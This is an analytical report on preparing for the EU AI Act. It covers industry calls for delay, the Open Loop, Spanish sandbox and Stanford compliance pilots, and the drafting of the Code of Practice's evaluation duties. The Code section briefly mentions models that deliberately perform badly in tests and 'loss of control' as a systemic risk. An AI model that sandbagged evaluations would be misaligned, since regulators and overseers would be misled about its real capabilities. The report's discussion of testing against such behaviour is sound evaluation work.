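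For planning, the published figures are most useful as a checklist of items that a budget might have missed. The hours a company spent on its last comparable project are a better guide to C. According to the survey, work on a vague requirement tends to cost more than the same work with a standard available, so an early estimate of C should be higher for anything that depends on a missing standard.

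### The case for waiting

In July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published "Stop the Clock", an open letter to the Commission. Its 58 listed signatories include the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French model developer Mistral. They asked for a two-year pause on both the duties for general-purpose models due that August and the high-risk requirements due a year later. The pause was meant to give companies time for "reasonable implementation" and lawmakers time to simplify the rules.

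Their best argument was that anyone who built to the general wording of the law risked having to rebuild when the details arrived. The Code of Practice was overdue, with the duties for general-purpose models only weeks away, and the high-risk standards did not exist. The European Commission's own planning supports this argument. The Commission had assumed in its impact assessment that a large set of standards could be ready within three to four years, in time for the rules to apply. When that assumption failed, companies still faced the date that had been based on it.

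For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI and found that they would have about six months to implement the standards but needed at least twelve. The authors have an interest in the result, since Kilian runs an AI testing company and signed the letter for the German AI Association, and Jäck works for General Catalyst's policy institute. But the complaint was widespread. In the Commission's consultation, 77.5% of companies developing AI named the timeline for the high-risk rules as their main difficulty, and the industry association Bitkom asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*.

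The letter was only a request to lawmakers, so even if its argument was good, companies had little reason to plan as if the deadline had moved. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, would decide by the end of August 2025 whether to pause if standards and guidelines were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models took effect before then, on 2 August. No amendment could have passed in the few weeks between the letter and that date, so a model provider should have set h close to 1. The high-risk requirements were over a year away, so a much lower value was reasonable for them, and lawmakers did later postpone them. A single value of h for the whole Act would have been wrong for one group of companies or the other.

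Opponents of the pause worried about its effect on companies' behaviour. According to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission on 9 July to oppose any delay. In their letter, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), they asked the Commission to focus on implementation and enforcement to protect people's rights and legal certainty. Consumer groups and some standards bodies told the Commission that slowing down could discourage companies from investing in compliance. In the formula, h falls when companies expect a delay, so more of them wait. They are then unprepared as the date approaches, which strengthens the argument for a delay.

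Waiting was also more likely to bring a company more time than easier requirements. According to the Commission's staff document, the proposed changes leave the substantive requirements for each level of risk unchanged. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment "only bought (itself) more time". A company that had put off its data checks in the hope of a lighter law still had to do them.

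### The case for starting early

The strongest practical reason to start early is the time implementation takes, which companies also cited when they asked for a pause. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the interview study, says a single technical standard realistically takes six to twelve months to implement, and the standards bodies were planning about 35 at the time. If that is even roughly right, a company that does nothing until the standards are final will miss the deadline unless it is postponed. A cautious company would have both asked for more time and started work in 2025.

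Starting early was fairly safe too, because the basic tasks in the Act's older provisions hardly changed. It also benefits other people immediately, since software that ranks applicants affects them from its first day on the market, whether the duties start in 2026 or 2027.

Companies that start early can pay twice, while competitors who wait pay once. A provider that had its whole conformity file ready for August 2026 gained no legal advantage when the date moved by 16 months, and will have to update the file before using it. Companies that already follow good practice may still have to pay to prove it. In the Commission's 2025 survey, 54% of respondents said that the Act's duty to train staff in AI had caused them extra costs because they were unsure what it required, even though they had been training staff before it existed.

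This objection is much stronger against early paperwork than against early testing. Filling in a form 16 months before the deadline makes nobody safer, so V for the form is close to zero and the company may as well wait until the latest date it can start without rushing. A test that finds the software rejecting qualified women is worth running now, even if the company later has to present the result in a different format. The argument from protection therefore supports starting early only on work that changes how the system behaves or what its developer knows about it.

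### Small firms and large laboratories

The formula uses averages, but a small firm may not survive long enough for them to matter. A company that builds early loses €90,000 if the clause behind the conformity file changes, while one that waits loses at most €60,000. The €30,000 difference is 3% of a year's profit for a firm that makes €1 million, but it could be a developer's salary for a start-up without profits. Such a start-up might reasonably wait even when h is 0.8, although the average slightly favours starting.

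Fixed costs also weigh more on a small firm. The Commission assumed in 2021 that most small and medium-sized companies produce one or at most two AI applications a year. A quality management system that costs €330,000 to set up adds that full amount to the cost of a firm's only product, but adds €16,500 per product if the firm has twenty. *Making digital regulation work* puts the annual cost of complying through standards at about €200,000 or more for small and medium-sized companies. That figure comes from the same interested parties as the interview study, but even if it is wrong, fixed costs are higher per product for a firm with fewer products.

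Paperwork rules are also more likely to change for small firms, as happened in successive versions of the documentation clause. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending a simplified quality management system from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. A small firm that had already built the full version would have wasted part of that work. When the Commission consulted a panel of small and medium-sized companies that year, the most common difficulty, reported by 30%, was uncertainty about the law's scope and which rules apply.

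A small provider of hiring software can still start by checking its data and recording the results in a plain format of its own, which costs little and mostly carries over. It should leave the forms and the formal management system until the rules for its size have settled, as long as it has worked out the last date for starting them. Its R may be higher than a larger company's for the same task, because it can't easily hire extra people in the final months.

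Starting before the text is final is usually worthwhile for a large laboratory that develops general-purpose models. It tests its models for its own reasons, so most of an evaluation pipeline would exist without the law and s is high. Its models reach many people, which raises V. R can be very large if missing paperwork or an unfinished test delays the release of a flagship model. The laboratory can also estimate q better because it has staff who follow the negotiations and comment on drafts.

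A large company can afford to contest a draft as well as prepare for it. Jackson (2025) reported in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had committed to signing the Code of Practice, while Meta refused and cited the concerns in the "Stop the Clock" letter. Meta still had to comply with the Act, so it needed tests and documentation that could satisfy the authorities without the Code.

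A large budget also makes waste easier to overlook. Losing €90,000 on a dashboard for indicators that never become law would alarm a start-up, but several teams in a large laboratory could each build one before anyone asked whether the indicators were likely to stay in the final text. The laboratory should apply the comparison to each item separately, as a small firm would, even though it can afford some mistakes.

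## Testing draft requirements in pilots

Trying out a draft requirement can show how long the work takes and whether anyone can do it as written. Careful reading shows which words may change, but it doesn't answer those questions. While the AI Act was still being negotiated, three groups set out to test parts of it. Open Loop, a programme supported by Meta, asked companies for their views on the requirements. Spain's government planned a regulatory sandbox, in which companies would apply the requirements to their own systems with guidance from a public authority. Researchers at Stanford University scored existing models against Parliament's draft, using only what the developers had published.

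The methods work at very different speeds. Stanford published its scores one day after Parliament's vote in June 2023, and Open Loop collected its answers in three weeks. Spain took three years to get from a draft decree to the closing ceremony.

### Open Loop: asking companies

In June and July 2022, Open Loop brought 62 people from 53 companies into a closed online forum. Its partners were two Estonian ministries and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. *Artificial intelligence act*, the programme's November 2022 report, describes how participants read extracts from the Commission's proposal and answered questions about roles (Article 3), risk management (Article 9), data quality (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11), and transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14).

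On data quality, the organisers asked whether it was feasible to expect data sets to have each of five properties. Participants thought relevance and representativeness were the most feasible, and disagreed about "appropriate statistical properties". They considered "free of errors" and "complete" unrealistic. Evo, a company that makes pricing software, wrote that "you will never find a data set that is error-free and complete". Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, pointed out that completeness depends on the use. For example, a set of job applications that is complete for warehouse jobs would not be complete for nursing jobs.

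The organisers then showed participants Parliament's softer version, which required errors to be removed "to the best extent possible". Some thought it was an improvement, but others objected that nobody could measure the best possible extent. Their objection still applies to the final Act, which uses the same phrase without a way to measure it.

Of the 40 participants who answered the question about documentation, half understood how much detail they had to give about how they developed their system. Most thought they could supply the information but expected it to take too much work. The language-services company Translated called one item "completely obscure" because it required photographs or illustrations of a product's external features and internal layout, which make little sense for software. The item is still in Annex IV of the final Act.

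Companies that built on someone else's pre-trained model had a more serious problem, because the annex required information about training data they had never seen. The final Act partly solves this through *Annex XII*, which requires the provider of a general-purpose model to tell companies that build on it what type of data it was trained on, where the data came from and how the provider curated them. A hiring company that had listed "ask the model supplier about its data" as an open task in 2022 would have identified a gap in the draft.

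Participants found the proposal's distinction between providers and users (its term for deployers) less clear when they applied it. Of 49 respondents, 23 described themselves only as providers, nine as both provider and user, and one only as a user. Asked whether the distinction is always clear in practice, 45% of 48 respondents said no. They explained that customers often supply training data or set requirements, and that most providers use other companies' AI. Describing a system's intended purpose was easier, and 77% were confident they could do it.

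In one invented case, an online retailer pays a consulting firm to build a model that selects job candidates. The firm uses an open-source framework and data from a marketing company, and the model turns out to be biased against women. When asked who was liable, participants most often named the retailer, then the consulting firm, and some named the data supplier. The organisers labelled the retailer the "user", but under the Act's definition, a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, so the retailer may well have had a provider's heavier duties. The question also mixed up liability with the Act's roles, which determine who must meet the Act's requirements, not who pays compensation.

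This case casts doubt on the finding that the definitions were clear "on paper". Open Loop notes that it did not check whether participants had assigned themselves the correct role. A similar gap appeared in risk management. Most of the 45 respondents said they understood "known and foreseeable risks", but when the organisers asked for examples, they mainly described causes, such as biased data or declining model performance, and said much less about the effects on people.

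### What became of Open Loop's recommendations

| Recommendation, 2022 | The 2024 Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the roles and how they interact more accurately | Keeps the two main roles, but requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers (Art. 25(4)) | Partly adopted |
| Give guidance on risk assessment, especially to small firms | The Commission must issue guidelines and consider small firms' needs (Art. 96) | Left for later |
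| Give methods or metrics for data quality | None in the Act; standards and guidelines are to supply them | Left for later |
| Revise "error free" and "complete" | "To the best extent possible" (Art. 10(3)) | Adopted |
| Give guidance, templates or metrics for technical documentation | A simplified form, for small companies only (Art. 11(1)) | Partly adopted |
| Give authorities enough qualified staff to assess the documentation | Member states must provide them (Art. 70(3)) | Already in the proposal |
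| Distinguish the audiences for explanations | Instructions for deployers (Art. 13) and a right to an explanation for affected people (Art. 86), but no distinction between daily operators and risk managers | Partly adopted |
| Ensure that there are enough workers qualified to oversee AI | Deployers must choose competent, trained overseers (Art. 26(2)) | Partly adopted |
| Create the conditions for effective sandboxes | At least one per member state, with no fines under the Act for participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith (Art. 57) | Adopted |

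A match in the table does not show that the pilot influenced the law. The French presidency had proposed the phrase "to the best extent possible" in January 2022, five months before the forum opened. Open Loop also suggested letting providers test systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, which Article 60 now allows, but it credits the idea to the French and Czech presidencies in its notes.

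The pilot was a fairly good forecast. A company that read the report in November 2022 could have correctly concluded that requirements that were impossible to meet would probably be softened, and that guidance on how much checking is enough would come late.

Its evidence on cost and difficulty is much weaker. No participant had to clean a data set, write a documentation file or time the work, so calling the burden "excessive" was a prediction. Of the 53 companies, 42 employed fewer than 50 people and four employed more than 250. About half the participants had little or no experience of complying with digital regulation.

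Meta also had an interest in the result, because it develops AI models that the law would cover. Most participants joined by personal invitation. In return, Meta offered them sessions with its AI researchers, and some who continued to the next phase received advertising credits. At least five of the companies had a different interest, because they sold AI governance products and demanding rules create customers for them.

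Meta's influence is easier to see in the summary of the survey than in the survey itself. *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*, Andrade and Zarra's post on Meta's website, presents six recommendations instead of the full report's nine. It includes a warning about red tape but omits the call for enough staff to assess the documentation and the overall finding that most participants considered the provisions clear and feasible. The full report is therefore the better source, and it is most trustworthy where others reached the same conclusion independently, as the Council did on error-free data.

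### Spain's sandbox: carrying the requirements out

Spain's government published a draft decree for its sandbox on 29 May 2023 and approved the final version on 7 November, according to Digital Policy Alert. The official text, BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023), uses the Council's position of 25 November 2022 as its reference. That position was almost a year old when the government approved the decree, and negotiators reached a deal a month later.

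The government expected the proposal to change, and in an annex to the decree it undertook to update the participants' technical documents after any important change that affected the sandbox. The decree also describes the participants' tasks in general terms. Article 11 requires them, among other things, to set up risk management, write technical documentation and make the system capable of keeping automatic logs. Their data must meet quality criteria that are set in the authority's specifications, not in the decree, so the government could replace "free of errors" with another standard without amending the decree.

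The decree's tests for whether a system counted as AI and whether it was high-risk carried over less well. The decree used the Council's definition of an AI system and counted a listed system as high-risk only if its output was relevant to a decision. The final Act changed both tests, so a borderline product such as a CV converter would have needed a new assessment.

Each participating provider first agreed an implementation plan with the authority and adapted its system, with support from technical guides and monthly group meetings. It then assessed its own compliance and submitted documents on its quality management, its system and its plan for monitoring the system after sale. Officials examined the documents and could ask for specific tests. If the work fell short, the provider had three months to correct it, and the authority could end its participation if it failed again. Providers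 that passed gained no legal advantage outside the sandbox, because the self-assessment did not count as a conformity assessment under the Act.

Some of the paperwork was specific to Spain. For example, every provider had to report on how implementing the requirements had affected the gender gap, which the AI Act does not require. A hiring company could reuse the measurements behind such a report in its bias testing, but it would not need the report itself in its conformity file.

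The ministry received 44 applications, including some from 18 small and medium-sized companies and six start-ups. It launched the sandbox in April 2025 with twelve high-risk systems from six sectors, including employment. The pilot was designed for a draft, but the AI Act had been in force for eight months by then, so the companies could work from the final law. The law still lacked its technical standards.

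The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) describes the sandbox's three phases, in which participants received training and advice on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked their compliance. *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), a notice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, adds that the checks were simulated conformity assessments. These covered records, such as where data came from and who oversaw the system, as well as performance, including error rates, robustness and demographic bias.

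Eleven systems had completed the programme by 12 June 2026, which shows that companies can carry out the Act's high-risk requirements before the standards are ready, at least with help. A company working on its own cannot judge from this how hard the work would be, because the decree admitted only systems close to market and participants had free access to experts and officials. Neither announcement reports how many hours the work took, what it cost or which requirements the systems failed at first, all of which a company would need to estimate its own costs.

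The main public result is a set of 16 guides that AESIA published in December 2025. Two are introductions, thirteen cover technical subjects and the last explains how to use a set of checklists. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the technical subjects include data governance, human oversight, logging, incident reporting and technical documentation. A company can use the checklists to find gaps in its compliance and plan how to close them. The introductory guides work through hypothetical cases, and AESIA offers the checklists and examples as a separate download. A small provider of hiring software could use this material to set up its first documentation file without paying a consultant to design one.

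The guides are not binding, and they can go out of date. AESIA says in *Resources for using AI* that it will revise them as standards develop and once lawmakers have approved the Digital Omnibus. The original December 2025 editions predate that 2026 amendment, so a company should check the date of its version and, if it is an older one, correct the high-risk deadlines and any reference to Article 10(5). The advice on how to test for bias should need much less revision.

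The guides may also remain useful after their own text is superseded, because AESIA says that the Commission's working group will use them as a basis for the European guidelines. Much of the work a Spanish company did to follow them could then already match the EU's advice, although the Commission is free to choose a different approach.

### Stanford: scoring models from outside

Parliament's 2023 draft put the same basic duties on every provider of a foundation model, roughly what the final Act calls a "general-purpose AI model". To see how far companies already met these duties, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues extracted 22 requirements from the draft (*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, 2023). They scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each of the twelve requirements they could assess from public information, for a maximum of 48 points.

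The draft did not define good compliance, so the researchers had to define it themselves. Their *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers' Compliance* gives one point for even a vague description of data sources, such as "Internet data", and further points for describing the stages of training, the size of each source and the specific sources used.

Two researchers scored every provider independently, and the whole team then settled the differences. Their agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. If p is the share of scores on which two people agree and c is the share expected by chance, then

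kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

If both researchers had used the five possible scores equally often, chance agreement (c) would be 20%, and a kappa of 0.74 would mean that they agreed on about 79% of the scores. This is good agreement for such vague requirements. It suggests that they applied the rubric in much the same way, but an authority might have chosen a different one.

The highest score, 36, went to BLOOM, an openly released model from BigScience and Hugging Face. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21 (Tech Brew, 2023). The lowest scores were 7 for Anthropic and 5 for the German company Aleph Alpha (Axios, *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023). Most providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. Openly released models scored well on data and computing resources, and closed ones on deployment requirements.

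Bommasani and colleagues concluded that providers could comply if they had enough incentive. Taking the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42. A closed provider could in principle reach that score, because it can describe its training data and still control access to its model. The obstacles were mainly commercial, since disclosure could help competitors or expose the provider to copyright claims.

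A low score did not necessarily mean that a provider lacked the practice. A company might have tested its model thoroughly and published nothing about it. This mattered more after lawmakers changed who receives the information. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) compared Parliament's draft with the final Act and found that the required disclosures were largely the same. But most now go to authorities or to companies that build on the model, and only one has to be public. A provider with complete private records and a score of 7 could have been closer to complying with the final Act than its score suggested.

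### The twelve requirements in the final Act

| Requirement scored in 2023 | Final Act | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Type and origin of data, in the technical documentation (Annex XI) | Kept for all |
| Data governance | A description of how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and bias | Kept for all, but only as documentation |
| Copyrighted training data | A public summary of all training content, copyrighted or not (Art. 53(1)(d)) | Kept for all and widened |
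| Computing power | Resources and training time, in the technical documentation | Kept for all |
| Energy | Known or estimated consumption; no duty to reduce it | Kept for all, but only as documentation |
| Capabilities and limitations | Information for companies that build on the model (Art. 53(1)(b)) | Kept for all |
| Risks and mitigations | A duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks (Art. 55(1)(b)) | Systemic-risk models only |
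| Evaluations | Results in the technical documentation (Art. 53(1)(a)) | Kept for all |
| Testing | A general account for all, but details of adversarial testing only for systemic-risk models | Mainly systemic-risk models |
| Machine-generated content | A duty to mark output, which now falls on providers of AI systems (Art. 50(2)) | Kept, but moved from models to systems |
| Member states where the model is available | No equivalent for models | Dropped |
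| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Annex XII | Kept for all |

Eight of the twelve requirements still apply to general-purpose models as a whole, although two of these have been reduced from a duty to act to a duty to describe. Two now apply only or mainly to systemic-risk models, one has moved to AI systems and one has been dropped. Another reader might classify testing differently, because every provider still has to document its testing process.

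"Kept for all" also has an exception for free and open-source models without systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that their providers do not need the technical documentation or the information for other developers, but must still provide a copyright policy and the public summary. A model like BLOOM, the best performer in 2023, would therefore have among the fewest duties under the final Act if its licence qualifies.

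A provider that had collected the facts for all twelve requirements in 2023 would have wasted little of that work. It would have wasted more effort designing public pages for facts that now go to the AI Office on request, or reducing energy use only to comply. The change also greatly affected who had to manage risks. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that only eight models exceeded the computing threshold for systemic risk in August 2024.

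The ten requirements that the team left out proved less stable. In their *Methodology*, the researchers explain that some were trivial, such as the provider's name, while others were too poorly defined to score before the law took effect. The unscored requirements included registration in a public EU database, a quality management system and safeguards against illegal content, none of which became a general duty for model providers. The cybersecurity requirement survived only for models with systemic risk.

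The scores therefore mostly covered paperwork requirements, which stayed in the final Act, and missed several duties that would have changed how companies worked. They also could not cover duties that lawmakers had not yet written. A provider with a perfect score of 48 might still have lacked a process for reporting serious incidents, which the Act requires for systemic-risk models, or a copyright policy, which it requires for all models.

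The number of requirements also depends on who counts them. Bommasani and colleagues found 25 for general-purpose AI in the final Act, while a later paper, *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, counts 31 for developers and classes 87% of them as disclosures. A company that reports meeting "80% of the requirements" should also say how it divided the text into requirements.

The Zurich start-up LatticeFlow later worked with research institutions in Bulgaria and Switzerland on COMPL-AI, an unofficial framework that tests language models themselves rather than scoring published documents. According to *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, leading models may meet the Act's requirements in some areas but probably not in others. Such test results are easier to reuse than a disclosure score, because a model's error rate stays the same when lawmakers change who has to be told about it.

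### Designing a pilot that outlasts the draft

A company can run its own small pilot on a few clauses. The results will stay useful longer if it first measures something about its system or its work and then compares the measurement with the draft. For example, the company can compare a count of errors with any later wording, whereas staff opinions on whether "free of errors" is feasible apply only to that phrase.

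Suppose the hiring company takes 1,000 job applications from its training data and has two people check every record independently. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 35, with 28 errors on both lists, so together they have found 47. The overlap also allows an estimate of how many they missed. The second checker found 28 of the first checker's 40 errors, or 70%. If she finds 70% of all errors, her 35 imply a total of

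(40 × 35) / 28 = 50.

About three errors therefore remain. A third person, at three minutes per record, would need 50 hours to look for them and might find two. The estimate of three is too low if the checkers all tend to miss the same kind of error, such as a false but plausible employment date. To test for this, the company should plant a few such errors and see whether the checkers find them.

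These numbers are useful under every version of Article 10(3). Under the 2021 proposal, the data fail. Under Parliament's 2023 wording, two independent checks would be good evidence that the company had "appropriately vetted" the data. Under the final Act, the company can argue that it has removed errors "to the best extent possible", because another 50 hours would remove only about two more. An authority might disagree if those errors were likely to deprive someone of a job, but the company could use the measurements to support its case. If the wording changes again, the company can keep the measurements and rewrite only the argument.

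The pilot should also record hours and costs, which neither Open Loop nor Stanford measured, and total them separately for work on the system and work on forms. The company can then use these figures instead of guesses to compare building early with waiting.

People often say they understand a clause when they would apply it wrongly. To check their understanding, the company can give the same case to two teams, such as legal and engineering, and compare their answers before the teams discuss the case. For the online retailer's hiring model, each team would have to name the provider and quote the words that make it the provider. If the answers differ, either the clause is unclear or a team has misunderstood it. A lawyer who did not take part should decide which.

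A pilot that uses only a typical product will miss problems at the edges of a definition, where many of the Act's changes occurred. The hiring company could include its ranking software, a simple CV converter and a tool built on another company's model. It should also invite an employer that uses the software. Open Loop had only one respondent who was purely a user, so it was poorly placed to learn what users need from providers. Spain's decree allowed users to take part together with their provider.

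Pilots that aim to influence the text have to finish before the negotiators do. Spain's participants started too late to change the Act, although their experience could still shape guidance. A company that only wants to prepare has more freedom over timing, but it should record which version it tested and plan a short review for each new draft. In the review, it compares its earlier measurements with the new clause and repeats a test only if the clause requires something the pilot did not measure. The Stanford group did something similar in 2024, when it applied one coding scheme to Parliament's draft, the group's own proposal and the final Act.

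Some pilots test only the wording of a requirement, and a reviewer can usually recognise them from their files. If these contain survey answers and suggested amendments but no test results, logs or corrected data, nobody has tried the requirement. It is also a bad sign if no participant could have failed, or if a provider could raise its score by publishing a vague sentence. The reviewer can then check which findings would still be useful under a later version of the clause. In the hiring company's pilot, the error counts, the hours and the list of missed errors would still be useful, but a finding that 60% of staff considered the old wording clear would not.

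## Preparing model evaluations while the Code of Practice was being drafted

The hiring company could try out a data-quality clause in a few weeks. A laboratory developing a large language model needs longer to prepare its evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The final Code of Practice appeared 23 days before the duties for such models began to apply. Until it was published, the laboratory had to work from drafts that changed every few months.

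### What Article 55 fixes and what it leaves open

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties were already law when work on the Code began, so no draft could remove them.

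The article doesn't specify which risks to test for, how hard a tester must try to bring out a dangerous ability, what "adequate" means, or who should run the tests. Recital 114 mentions only "internal or independent external testing". The Act therefore fixed who had to act and what they had to do, but left the Code to settle how well they must do it and what evidence was needed. In the Act's older provisions, the standard of work was the part that changed most often, so a laboratory had good reason to expect it to change again.

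The chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups led the drafting. The European Commission published their first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third in March 2025. The first draft was fairly general. Digital Policy Alert summarises it as requiring continuous assessment and "best-in-class evaluation practices", and respondents asked the chairs to define terms such as "scientific rigour".

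In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues responded with definitions and numerical targets. They also warned that they might have left a passage unchanged only because they had not had time to address it. Wording shared by the first two drafts was therefore a much weaker sign of stability than wording shared by the Council and Parliament, since the same people had written both drafts within five weeks.

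### The second draft's sixteen indicators

In the second draft, each commitment stated a general aim, and measures explained how to meet it. Some measures had "key performance indicators", which set a number for tracking progress. Commitment 10, on collecting evidence about risks, contained twelve measures and sixteen indicators.

Many of the indicators refer to risk tiers, which each provider defines for itself. Others refer to the Model Report, in which a provider explains to the AI Office how it assessed a model and why it decided to release it.

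| Subject | Indicators and targets | Number | Reason for removal, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not tied to one model | An average of two kinds of evidence for the highest tier | 1 | Open to gaming |
| State-of-the-art evaluations | 80% of evaluations for the highest tier; 50% for lower tiers | 2 | Open to gaming |
| Scientific rigour | 75% with high internal and external validity; 50% of those for the highest tier reproduced; 25% fully portable; 100% with uncertainty reported | 4 | Open to gaming |
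| Elicitation | Engineering hours at 75% of those on the largest non-safety project for the highest tiers; 33% for lower tiers | 2 | Unsuited to many providers, and insufficient |
| Exploratory safety research | 10% of research hours | 1 | Open to gaming |
| Sharing methods | Guidance shared with ten parties; three new tools, each shared with at least five others | 2 | Open to gaming, with possible perverse incentives |
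| Forecasting | 10% of evaluations allow some forecasting | 1 | None given for this indicator |
| Monitoring after release | At least three methods for 75% of risks at the highest tiers; at least one for 50% of risks at lower tiers; usable evidence from 50% of licensees | 3 | Inflexible and open to gaming |

Small companies had a target of zero for portability, exploratory research and sharing.

An evaluation has internal validity if its result is correct for the test itself, for example because the sample was large enough and the model had not seen the answers in training. It has external validity if the result also predicts how the model behaves outside the test. Other researchers reproduce an evaluation when they repeat the method and get a consistent result. An evaluation is portable if they can easily set it up and run it.

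The elicitation target addressed a basic weakness of testing, that a test reveals only the abilities the tester manages to bring out. A model may give poor answers when a laboratory asks it a few plain questions about attacking a computer network, but good ones to a criminal who gives it better tools and a thousand attempts. The chairs therefore asked laboratories to put roughly as much effort, measured in engineering hours, into eliciting the most dangerous abilities as into their leading research projects.

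This target was hard to apply. If a laboratory's largest non-safety project took 20,000 engineering hours, the target would be 15,000. The wording doesn't make clear whether this covers all the evaluations for the highest tiers together or each one separately, so a laboratory with ten evaluations would have to budget for either 15,000 or 150,000 hours. The laboratory could also halve the target by splitting its largest project in two, without doing any more testing.

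### Why the third draft removed the indicators

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no performance indicators. The chairs explained that they had strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final Code.

The safety and security part of the third draft gives the reasons measure by measure. The chairs wrote that thirteen of the sixteen indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means reaching a number without achieving what it stands for. For example, a laboratory with ten evaluations for its highest tier, six of them state-of-the-art, scores 60% and misses the target of 80%. If it leaves three of the weaker evaluations out of its report, it scores six out of seven, or 86%, and meets the target with less evidence.

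The objection applies less well to the indicator for reporting uncertainty, because a laboratory can meet the 100% target only by reporting uncertainty for every evaluation it uses, which is what the chairs wanted. They kept the substance of this indicator in the third draft as a duty to document the uncertainty in evaluation results. For elicitation, a team can spend 15,000 engineering hours on poor prompts. The chairs argued that counting hours would not be enough, and that it did not suit the size and structure of many providers.

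Removing the numbers also made it harder to tell when a laboratory had reproduced enough of its results. The laboratory and the AI Office could check a target of 50%, but they have to argue about what a general duty of reproducibility requires. Companies in the Open Loop pilot had objected to removing errors "to the best extent possible" for the same reason.

The final text gives the AI Office another way to check quality. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) requires the Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official who reads them may notice problems that a percentage would hide, such as a model refusing to answer because of a safeguard or a software fault ending the test early.

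A laboratory could have seen in December 2024 that the indicators were a risky basis for planning. The second draft labelled them "potential" in their heading, and its opening statement called them "preliminary, and subject to review and revision". The targets were useful for estimating how much work the chairs had in mind, but were not a sound basis for a reporting system.

### Five requirements from December 2024 to July 2025

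| Requirement | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Match the best-known techniques and the abilities of realistic misusers; for the most severe risks, roughly match the effort on leading non-safety projects | Bring out the upper limit of the model's abilities, in proportion to the risk; no comparison of hours | Use at least state-of-the-art techniques; match relevant misusers and the expected use of the model |
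| Scientific rigour | Internal and external validity, reproducibility and portability; aim for the standards of peer review | No portability; results reported to the AI Office must be good enough for a major conference or leading journal | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk to those already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to assess it; excused if a good-faith search finds no qualified assessor | Required unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe"; excused if best efforts find no assessor | Required unless the model is as safe as a reference model, or safer; excused if an early search finds no qualified evaluator |
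| Risks to be tested | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | A list of selected risks, plus others that are foreseeable and specific to the most advanced capabilities | Four; discrimination is only an example to consider when looking for further risks |
| Security of model weights | RAND SL3, with a list of measures | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent, with the measures as illustrations | A goal set by the provider, with listed measures or equivalent ones; RAND's report is a reference point |

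The elicitation requirements changed least in substance. In every version in the table, a laboratory has to try at least as hard to draw out the model's capabilities as the people who might realistically misuse it, and has to guard against a model that deliberately performs badly in tests. The final Code links elicitation more explicitly to expected use, so if customers are likely to connect the model to a web browser and let it work for hours, the laboratory has to test it with similar tools. The second draft already contained much of this in a separate measure on models as parts of larger systems.

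The third draft, in March, raised the standard for rigour by comparing it to that of a conference paper. Appendix 3 of the final Code is less specific and omits the comparison. A laboratory that planned from the third draft alone might have prepared a formal, conference-style write-up of each result. The underlying work, such as using large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data, is useful under all three versions.

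The second draft's list of risks covered cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, illegal discrimination and loss of human oversight. The final list drops illegal discrimination and renames loss of human oversight "loss of control". Some descriptions also changed. For example, manipulation now includes targeting a few "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, so a laboratory that had tested only mass political persuasion would need to add test cases.

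Discrimination was the largest removal. It had a weaker legal basis than the other four, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can also reject job applicants because of their names. The second draft listed this test among its criteria for choosing risks, so a reader who applied it to each item could have seen that discrimination was at risk of removal. There was also a good case for keeping it, because the same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and a biased model can pass its bias on to thousands of products. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, objected in its response to the third draft that the range of risks had narrowed.

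Providers may still have to deal with discrimination under the final Code. They must list risks that could be systemic, and Samwald and colleagues give non-discrimination as one example to draw on and discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. A provider that concludes its model creates no systemic risk of this kind doesn't have to run the full set of evaluations. The company that sells hiring software still has to look for bias under Article 10, and it should not assume that the developer of its language model has done so.

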